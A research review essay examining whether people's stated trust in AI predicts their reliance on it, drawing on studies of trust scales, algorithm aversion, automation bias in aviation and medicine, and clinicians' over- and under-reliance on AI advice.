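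These results don't show whether trust caused people to follow the AI, because participants reported their trust after deciding. They also don't show whether following it was wise, because the scenario had no correct answer. People who said they were more familiar with AI trusted its competence less but were more likely to follow it, which suggests that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. These people may not have known more about AI, though. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores and found a correlation of only about 0.06.

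The strongest evidence that trust and reliance are linked concerns what people intend to do. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) tested the Trust in Automation Scale, a widely used 12-item questionnaire, and created a three-item version covering how confident people are in an assistant, how reliable they find it and whether they can trust it. In one of their studies, 182 people read about a virtual assistant that performed either well or badly, then completed one version of the scale and said whether they would follow the assistant's recommendation. Trust predicted that intention with a coefficient of 0.75 on the short scale and 0.83 on the full one, even after controlling for the assistant's performance.

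This shows that the scale measures something people consider relevant to relying on AI. But participants only read a description, and nobody had to act on the assistant's advice. The questions about trust and intention were also nearly the same, as in the medical studies that Kleine combined. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions and call for studies of actual behaviour. When Ranes and colleagues used the same 12-item scale with their aviators, it did not predict behaviour.

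### Trust between people

Economists had a similar problem with survey questions about trust in other people. In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, 196 of whom took part in experiments with real money three to four weeks later. In one experiment, a student could send up to $15 to a partner. The researchers doubled the money, and the partner decided how much to return. The amount sent measured trust, because the sender could lose it all. In another, students said how much they would value an envelope that held $10 and was addressed to them if someone dropped it in public. A student who expected strangers to return it would value it more.

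The researchers tried ten broad questions about trust, including whether "most people can be trusted", and none correlated significantly with trusting behaviour in either experiment. Two more precise questions about trusting strangers did predict it, as did questions about past behaviour, such as how often students lent money to friends. Together, the past-behaviour questions had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount sent. The broad questions were better at predicting how much students returned when someone trusted them (0.34), so they measured something closer to trustworthiness than to trust.

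Weber, McEvily and Radzevick report that the few studies to measure both attitudes and behaviour have generally found little relationship between them. But this finding is disputed. In a large sample of German households, some survey questions about trust did predict how much people sent. Glaeser and colleagues also say their sample was too small to rule out a weak link. With about 98 senders, a correlation had to reach about 0.2 to be significant.

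This research supports the doubts about AI polls only by analogy, because it concerns trusting strangers with money rather than trusting software. But it suggests that a pollster would learn more by asking people whether they have acted on a chatbot's medical advice than by asking whether they trust AI.

### Whether weak measurement hides a stronger link

A low correlation might mean only that researchers measured trust or reliance badly. Random errors in either measure make the correlation between them smaller. The reliability of a measure, which is separate from the reliability of a machine, is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

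observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of behaviour measure).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.28, so a moderate relationship will look weak.

Reliance is often harder to measure well than trust, because one decision reveals little about a person's habits. Someone may follow an aid once because she is tired or happens to agree with it. These chance influences average out over many decisions. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.5 between trust and reliance, a reliability of 0.8 for the trust measure, and a reliability of 0.1 for a single decision.

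| Decisions recorded per person | Reliability of the behaviour measure | Correlation researchers would observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 36 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

This may partly explain why Pharmer and colleagues, who recorded 40 decisions per student, found a closer relationship than Yazan and colleagues, who had only one final decision from each person.

Measurement error probably doesn't explain all of Patton's low average. If the trust questionnaires have a reliability of 0.8 and the behaviour measures 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true one of about 0.27. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the reliability of the behaviour measures would have to be about 0.11, roughly what we would expect if the studies had recorded little more than one decision per person. The trust questionnaires are unlikely to be the main source of error. McGrath and colleagues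 report reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.97 for their two scales, although these figures measure only how well people's answers to different items agree, not whether people would answer the same way a month later. A single poll question is probably less reliable.

In the Harvard study, measurement error could explain more. Trust in the two experiments had a correlation of only 0.16, although both were meant to measure trusting behaviour. If they measured the same trait equally well, each had a reliability of 0.16, and even a perfect questionnaire would correlate at most 0.4 with either. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.2, which a study of 98 senders could easily miss.

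Noise could also explain some of the difference between the effects of accuracy on trust and on reliance. With random error, the observed effect size is the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If better automation had the same true effect on both, and the reliabilities were 0.8 for trust and 0.4 for reliance, the effect on trust would look 1.4 times as large. That would account for a good part of the twofold difference that Patton and Wickens found.

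The corrected correlation describes how people's underlying trust relates to their usual behaviour. Someone reading a poll has only the answers, which contain errors, so the uncorrected correlation is the relevant one for predicting who relies on AI from those answers.

### Comparing people, occasions and years

Most of these correlations compare different people at one time, so they can't show what happens when one person's trust changes. In the made-up example below, three people use a weak tool and then a stronger one, and rate their trust in each out of 10.

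| Person | Trust in weak tool | Reliance on weak tool | Trust in strong tool | Reliance on strong tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 60% | 5 | 70% |
| Ben | 5 | 75% | 7 | 85% |
| Cara | 7 | 60% | 9 | 70% |

For each tool, the correlation between trust and reliance across the three people is zero. Cara may simply give higher ratings than Ana, and Ben may rely on the tools more because he has more work to do. But each person trusts the stronger tool more and relies on it more. Across all six pairs of figures, the correlation is 0.30. All three results are correct, but the first compares people using the same tool, the second compares tools used by the same person, and the third combines both comparisons.

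A single trust rating per person also can't reflect changes in reliance from case to case. In the second ship experiment, students followed 81% of the aid's recommendations on the easiest problems and 64% on the hardest, where the aid made more errors, but they rated their trust only once, at the end.

The weak correlation across people is therefore a bigger problem for the view that low trust causes under-use than for the view that people learn from experience. It suggests that a poll can't reliably identify who uses AI too little. But as people learn, each person's reliance could still follow changes in their own trust, even if those who trust AI most aren't the ones who rely on it most. To test that, researchers need to follow the same people over time, as some experiments do while changing a system's accuracy.

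A country's average trust in AI can change from year to year for reasons that affect trust and reliance differently. If trust falls because AI tools are making more mistakes, the experiments on accuracy suggest that reliance should fall too. But people who lose trust because they dislike the companies or the government may have no reason to stop using a tool that works.

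## Whether reported trust follows how accurate a system is

Trust polls can track warranted reliance only if people's trust in a system rises and falls with its accuracy. In the experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed, greater accuracy raised trust on average. But AI systems keep changing after people have formed an opinion of them, and experiments that change an aid's accuracy partway through are less encouraging.

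### When an aid's accuracy changes

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, showed people images of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and asked which colour there was more of. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation and could then change their answer, but they never learned which answers were right. After 25 practice trials without the aid, they did 300 trials with it, in six blocks of 50. For one group, the aid was right 50% of the time in the first block and improved by 10 percentage points a block until it was perfect. For the other, it started perfect and got worse at the same rate. Every ten trials, participants used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

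The researchers recruited 139 people online and dropped those whose first answers were so inaccurate that they were probably not paying attention, leaving 40 in each group. Trust did not differ between the groups or change detectably in either group over the six blocks.

Reliance did change, though only slightly. Holland and colleagues measured it as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer. That share rose by about 2 percentage points per block as the aid improved and fell by about 3 points per block as it got worse. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant by itself.

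Asking these people about trust would not have revealed the change in their behaviour. But the change doesn't prove that they noticed the aid's accuracy. As an aid improves, more of its disagreements with a person come when the person is wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers. Suppose a participant's first answers are right 65% of the time. When the aid disagrees, she switches 40% of the time if she was right and 60% of the time if she was wrong. She will then switch in 47% of disagreements with a 50% accurate aid and 60% of disagreements with a perfect one. That is a rise of about 2.6 points per block, close to what Holland and colleagues found, even if she learns nothing about the aid.

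The experiment followed an earlier one from the same laboratory, in which participants saw the recommendation before answering. Trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving toward perfect accuracy. When the aid instead began at 70% accuracy, trust rose as it improved. With only two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so participants who started with such an aid may have stopped paying attention to it.

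Reported trust also failed to follow accuracy when participants received feedback. Lack of feedback could have explained the earlier results, because Strickland et al. (2024) treat people as learning about automation by repeatedly seeing whether it was right, and Holland's participants never saw this. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore ran a similar experiment with 80 people who saw the correct answer after every trial. Trust still did not change over the blocks. The group that started with a perfect aid trusted their aid more throughout than the other group did, even though by the last block it was right only half the time and the other group's was perfect.

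Some of that gap would be reasonable if people judged the aid by its whole record.

| Block | Improving aid: accuracy now | Improving aid: average so far | Worsening aid: accuracy now | Worsening aid: average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

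First impressions seem to have lasted longer than the record justified. People who judged the aid by its average accuracy so far would also have trusted the worsening aid more until the very end, but the gap between the two groups' trust would have shrunk with each block, and it did not. The evidence for the gap is weaker than it looks because the statistical test appears to count each person's six blocks as independent observations.

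Small improvements are hard to notice even with feedback. Suppose a tool improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, and a user checks 50 answers before the change and 50 after. About one time in ten, the second set will look no better than the first by chance. People may also make poor use of the evidence they have. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that the way people observed changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the probabilities would predict.

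Trust also seems to become less responsive with time. According to earlier research summarised in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, failures lower trust more than successes raise it, and trust stabilises as people keep using the same system. People who settled on a view of chatbots some years ago may therefore have barely revised it since. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people by how their trust changes with experience, and some don't follow the pattern expected of someone who weighs each new result. A flat average could therefore combine people whose trust follows accuracy with others whose trust moves the opposite way.

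### When trust does follow accuracy

Trust follows accuracy more clearly when different people use aids of different quality. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with an aid recommending one of them. The aid was 65% reliable for about half the participants and 90% reliable for the rest. It counted as reliable on a mission only when both its recommendation and the information behind it were correct. After each mission, participants learned whether the aid had been right.

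At the end, average trust was 2.30 out of 5 for the worse aid and 3.14 for the better one, a large difference. If we picked one user of each aid at random, the user of the better aid would report more trust about 80% of the time. Still, the better aid's average was barely above the middle of the scale, so a middling trust rating doesn't mean that a system is often wrong.

Gegoff and colleagues told participants that the worse aid was "only reasonably reliable" and the better one "highly reliable", so some of the difference in reported trust may come from participants repeating these descriptions. Information can affect trust even when accuracy stays the same. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who learned how often a target recognition system gave false alarms trusted it more than people who did not. But they trusted it no less when the false alarm rate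 was high than when it was low, with overall reliability held constant.

| Experiment | How accuracy varied | Feedback on each trial | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment | Rose from 50% to 100% | No | Fell |
| Earlier experiment | Fell from 100% to 50% | No | Fell |
| Earlier experiment | Rose from 70% to 100% | No | Rose |
| Holland and colleagues | Rose from 50% to 100%, or the reverse | No | No detectable change |
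| Holland and Neyedli | Rose from 50% to 100%, or the reverse | Yes | No change, but higher if the aid started well |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Fixed at 65% or 90% | Yes | Higher for the better aid |

Feedback alone doesn't explain when trust follows accuracy, because trust sometimes did so without feedback and sometimes didn't with it. The aid's initial accuracy seems to matter more. People who began with an accurate aid trusted it more in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, as they did in Gegoff's, where the aid's accuracy never changed. People had trouble revising their trust later.

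The public's experience of AI is more like the experiments in which accuracy changed. AI systems have improved over several years, and people have often used them without finding out whether a particular answer was right. The steady level of trust in Quinnipiac's polls is therefore weak evidence about whether AI became more accurate between 2025 and 2026.

Stated trust can also stay the same when people use a system better. Gegoff and colleagues gave some participants a more detailed display of how the aid had reached its scores. In 94% of cases where the aid's recommendation was correct, these participants accepted it and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate, compared with 88% for the other participants. They also took 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision, while the others took 18. However, they did not report trusting the aid more than the others did.

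### Losing trust after seeing mistakes

Seeing a system's mistakes can make people abandon it even when it is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people act as a business school admissions officer and predict how students had ranked against their classmates. A statistical model made predictions for the same students. Some participants saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

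Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model and $1.38 by using their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in three more studies that varied what people saw, including one in which participants chose between the model and another person. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's results and a person's saw the model do better. The researchers ran the largest study, with 1,036 people, because some similar studies had earlier given weaker results. It directly replicated another study in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

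Participants' confidence in the model also fell after they saw its results, from about 3.1 to 2.6 out of 5 in the first study. Seeing their own mistakes did not consistently lower their confidence in themselves. Participants in the first study also estimated how often the model's predictions and their own would be within 5 percentiles of the truth. The actual rates can be calculated from the bonuses, which paid $1 for each prediction that close. The model earned an average of $1.78 from ten predictions, so it succeeded 17.8% of the time.

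| Results participants saw first | Believed success rate of model | Believed success rate of self | Believed lead of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.5% | 37.0% | 9.5 points |
| Their own | 47.6% | 27.2% | 20.4 points |
| The model's | 28.2% | 32.7% | −4.4 points |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% | 5.1 points |
| *Actual success rate* | *17.8%* | *13.8%* | *4.0 points* |

All four groups overestimated the model's performance, but people who saw its results overestimated it less. Those who saw both sets of results estimated the model's lead almost correctly. Their trust fell and their calibration improved, as the learning view predicts, yet they made worse choices than people who had seen no results. Participants answered the questions about trust and performance after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice.

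In the largest study, seeing results made people's estimates of a model's accuracy better on one question and worse on another. Participants and the model predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Asked how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, people who had seen no results said 30 and people who had seen both sets of results said 16. The true figure was 6. Asked how many places off the model's predictions were on average, those who had seen no results said 5.1 and those who had seen both sets said 6.5. The true figure was about 4.3, so both groups were too pessimistic, and those who had seen results were more so.

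Beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain whether people bet on the model. In the largest study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with findings of algorithm aversion because, they note, the influential studies of aversion tested people who had seen an algorithm err. Even in Dietvorst's studies, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves.

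The result may apply less to chatbots. Dietvorst's participants had to choose either the model's predictions or their own for every prediction that counted towards their bonus, while chatbot users can choose each time whether to rely on the chatbot and can edit its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. People who have lost some trust in a chatbot may therefore keep using it and correct its answers.

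### What people think language models know

A language model's answers often come with explanations, so users can judge an answer by its explanation as well as by the model's record. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people judge such answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

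Steyvers and colleagues used two measures. To calculate the first, expected calibration error, they grouped answers by how confident people were, took the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting larger groups more. The second, the area under the curve (AUC), measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

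Suppose a user judges 100 answers as follows.

| Her estimate | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Her calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 points, and her AUC is 0.55, counting ties as half. If she lowers her estimates to 60% and 50%, she becomes perfectly calibrated, but her AUC stays at 0.55. A trust survey might pick up the fall in her confidence, but she would be no better at telling which answers to reject.

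Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations did badly on both measures. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, with a calibration error of about 29 points for GPT-3.5. Their AUC was about 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and 0.60 for PaLM2. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers had much higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.78, so those probabilities contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

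In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how much uncertainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC for this ability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to count as evidence that length affected it. If chatbots start giving longer answers, trust in them could rise even if their accuracy stays the same.

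People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, calibration and discrimination improved. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most participants knew too little about the subjects. When they overrode a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

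The overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers picked similar numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A participant who expected 80% accuracy based on everyday use would have looked badly overconfident. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because AUC doesn't depend on what share of the answers is right. All three models are now old, and the same estimates might be too low for today's models.

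### Making a chatbot seem more human

A chatbot's manner might affect people's confidence without making it more accurate, as longer explanations did and as the polished interface does in Jacovi and colleagues' example. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* with 2,400 people in six countries. Everyone chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. For some participants, it had a human name, used emojis and varied its response speed. For others, it was warm and asked friendly questions. The remaining participants got both treatments or neither.

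Afterwards, participants answered questions about how much they trusted the chatbot, including whether they trusted its information to be correct. They also played a game like the one Glaeser and colleagues ran between students, but with an AI as the partner. Each participant started with 100 points, which were worth money, and could send any number of them to the AI, which received triple that amount. A participant who sent 50 points and got back half of the resulting 150 would finish with 125.

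People rated the most humanlike version as more human than the least humanlike one, but they didn't send it more points. The difference in points sent was 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2. People also rated it no more competent or intelligent. In this respect, their trust was appropriate, because it didn't change with a feature that has no bearing on accuracy.

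Some humanlike features raised reported trust among Brazilian participants and lowered it among Japanese participants. But there were only about 100 people per version in each country, and the researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. If the features had no effect, about 5 of these 108 comparisons would still look significant by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory.

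The game also measured a different kind of trust from the kind that matters when deciding whether to check an answer. Participants knew the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so they had to guess whether it would share them. A participant who expected it to keep all the points should have sent nothing, even if she thought its cooking advice was excellent.

### Whether using current AI corrects people's beliefs

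More recent evidence concerns how useful people think AI is rather than how accurate they think it is. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 2,691 people, on short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5. On the easiest tasks it made people 10 seconds slower, partly because writing a prompt took so long. People accurately estimated how long the tasks would take without AI, so the error came almost entirely from their beliefs about AI.

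Someone may have little trust in a chatbot's accuracy and still overestimate how much time it saves. Using it may also be reasonable when it saves no time, since participants who had to use AI reported less mental effort than those who worked alone. That reduction was also smaller than people expected.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether experience corrects the mistake. They randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it for two more easy tasks. Those who had used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had not, and they were less likely to think that the tasks would be quicker without it. This suggests that using AI is not enough for people to learn about it, at least over a single session. But participants had done each of the first tasks in only one way, so they could not directly compare how long it took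 with and without AI.

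## Whether people now rely on AI too much or too little

Yu and colleagues' participants asked a chatbot to do sums they could have done faster themselves, while many of Dietvorst's participants refused to use a model that would have earned them more money. People evidently make both mistakes, so lower trust helps only where over-reliance does more harm than under-reliance. Suppose a user and a tool disagree on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. If the tool is right on 70, and lower trust makes the user follow it 10 percentage points less often, she avoids 3 errors but makes 7 new ones. Those numbers swap if the tool is right on only 30.

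### Omission and commission errors in a simulated cockpit

Research on over-reliance began with aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, gave no prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were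 always accurate.

An error of omission happens when someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it. An error of commission happens when someone follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it did not report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

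| Events | Number | Mistakes without the aid | Mistakes with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | About 0 | 3.9 |
| All | 100 | 16.3 | 11.3 |

According to the 1999 abstract, people without the aid outperformed people with it. On these figures, that is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but the students with the aid made fewer mistakes overall. Each correct prompt prevented about 0.13 mistakes, and each failure added about 0.52. If the students' habits had stayed the same, the aid would have prevented more mistakes than it added if it failed on fewer than about one in five events.

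On average, the students thought the aid was about 81% reliable at announcing events and 82% reliable in its instructions, when the true figure for both was 94%. A trust survey would have shown that they underestimated the aid, yet they followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) uses attention to explain both automation bias and complacency, which is the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Researchers had usually studied the two separately. Complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

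Skitka's experiment fits this account. The joystick needed constant attention, while the gauges rarely seemed to need any until the aid announced something. A student who has stopped looking at the gauges will make an omission error if the aid gives no prompt and a commission error if it gives a wrong one. Commission errors can also happen when people look at the gauge but give it less weight than the aid. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, which weakens the defense that they neglected the gauges to do better with the joystick.

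If inattention is the main cause, making people more sceptical may do little to help those who are too busy to look. Changing their workload or the display could help more, even if their stated trust stays the same.

### Clinicians who accept wrong advice

The best-known experiment in medicine predates the use of chatbots in hospitals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this design.

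| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are large, and experience reduced but did not eliminate them. But the comparison is between the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how well they would have done alone. Some of the gap comes from right suggestions helping them.

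In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

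Language models can mislead physicians too, even those trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

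NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians given flawed AI recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used them.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the 14.4-point gap in first-choice diagnoses corresponds to a gap of about 29 points on those cases. That is a serious effect for physicians who had just learned to expect such errors. But every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the results don't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

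### Clinicians who reject good advice

Evidence of under-reliance dates from the first trials of language models in diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

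The physicians would apparently have done much better by copying the model's answers. But they may have written worse prompts than the researchers did, in which case they never saw the better answers. Low scores among people with access to a good model are therefore only indirect evidence that they rejected good advice.

More direct evidence requires recording what people think before they see the advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined experiments on over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings: knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and three kinds of endoscopy. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. The AI was right about 80% of the time in most settings.

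When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians changed their answer to match it only 28% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer roughly four to six times as often as they gave it up (the paper's text and table give slightly different pooled figures). But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they still kept their answer nearly twice as often as they corrected it. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that rejecting good advice is the larger problem.

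They also report "appropriate reliance" of just 28%, but the other 72% can include cases where clinicians handled the advice well. The measure covers every case, including those where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. When both were right, it counts the case as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence rose.

*Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, covers 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but its data are mostly or entirely the same as the first paper's, so it adds little or no independent evidence. Both papers describe 21 professionals reading 20 ECGs, seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays, 274 people assessing endoscopy videos, and the same kind of MRI study. They also share two authors. The endoscopy study counts as one setting in one paper and three in the other.

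The two analyses use overlapping data but report very different rates of appropriate reliance. Campagner and colleagues report 51% overall, while Cabitza and colleagues report 28%. For ECGs, Campagner and colleagues report 52%, the highest of their four settings, while Cabitza and colleagues report 17%, the lowest of their six. How each analysis treats cases where the clinician and AI agreed could explain much of the difference. Both find that clinicians erred more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, so that finding is more reliable than either analysis's percentages.

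Whether the clinicians were wrong to keep their own answers so often depends on how accurate they were without help. On the MRI scans, the radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the AI was right 80% of the time. The radiologists changed their answers in only 13% of disagreements, but always following the AI would have raised their accuracy by just one percentage point. On the ECGs, clinicians were right 56% of the time alone and the AI was right 70% of the time. They changed their answers in 32% of disagreements, and always following the AI would have raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points. The ECG readers therefore had a much better reason to defer more, if they could have known how accurate the AI was.

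In two settings, including the X-rays, the AI was less accurate than the average clinician. The orthopaedists still deferred to it more often than anyone else, in 44% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by 9 points. They must have been good at telling which advice to take, though the sample was small, with seven people reading 12 images each.

Broader reviews also find that people often fail to benefit from good AI. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion found that people distrust or override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The magazine also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone.

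### An experiment that counts both errors

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both too much and too little reliance without planting wrong answers. The study tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries with CORA, an assistant built on the language model Llama 4 Scout. CORA looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and could then revise their own answers.

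Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts allow a breakdown of all 736 decisions.

| Before the advice | Decisions | Physician right afterwards | Physician wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Both right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| All | 736 | 608 | 128 |

Physicians took CORA's advice in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right and rejected it in 64.6% of the cases where only the physician was right. The two failure rates were almost equal, but physicians missed 61 right answers by rejecting good advice and lost 17 by accepting bad advice, because CORA was right in 171 of the 219 decisions where only one of them was.

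Trusting CORA less would have made these physicians less accurate. If they had followed it 10 percentage points less often in those 219 decisions, they would have corrected about 17 fewer wrong answers and kept about 5 more right ones. They would have been right 87.5% of the time if they had always followed CORA, and 94% of the time if they had followed it only when its answer was better than theirs.

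The citations helped physicians tell CORA's right answers from its wrong ones, but physicians overreacted to them. When a physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, resistance to wrong answers fell from 92% to 35%. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk. But in disagreements where only one side was right, CORA was right 84% of the time when the physician saw support, and physicians followed it in about 75% of those cases. When the physician saw no support, CORA was right 67% of the time, and physicians followed it in about 25% of cases. Following an answer that seemed well supported was usually the better choice, so much of the over-reliance was reasonable given what physicians knew at the time. Their larger mistake was dismissing answers that seemed unsupported, because CORA was still right twice as often as they were in those disagreements.

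A stronger model than CORA's was also available. In a separate test without physicians, CORA was 93% accurate when it ran on GPT-5. When a system makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of its disagreements with a given user are the user's mistakes, so rejecting its advice does more harm.

### What tips the balance

People seem to defer more to AI when they see its answer before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that found this in both laypeople and physicians. Among physicians, explanations from a language model had an especially strong effect when they came first. Cabitza's clinicians always answered first, and they may have held on to their answers partly because they had already committed to a diagnosis.

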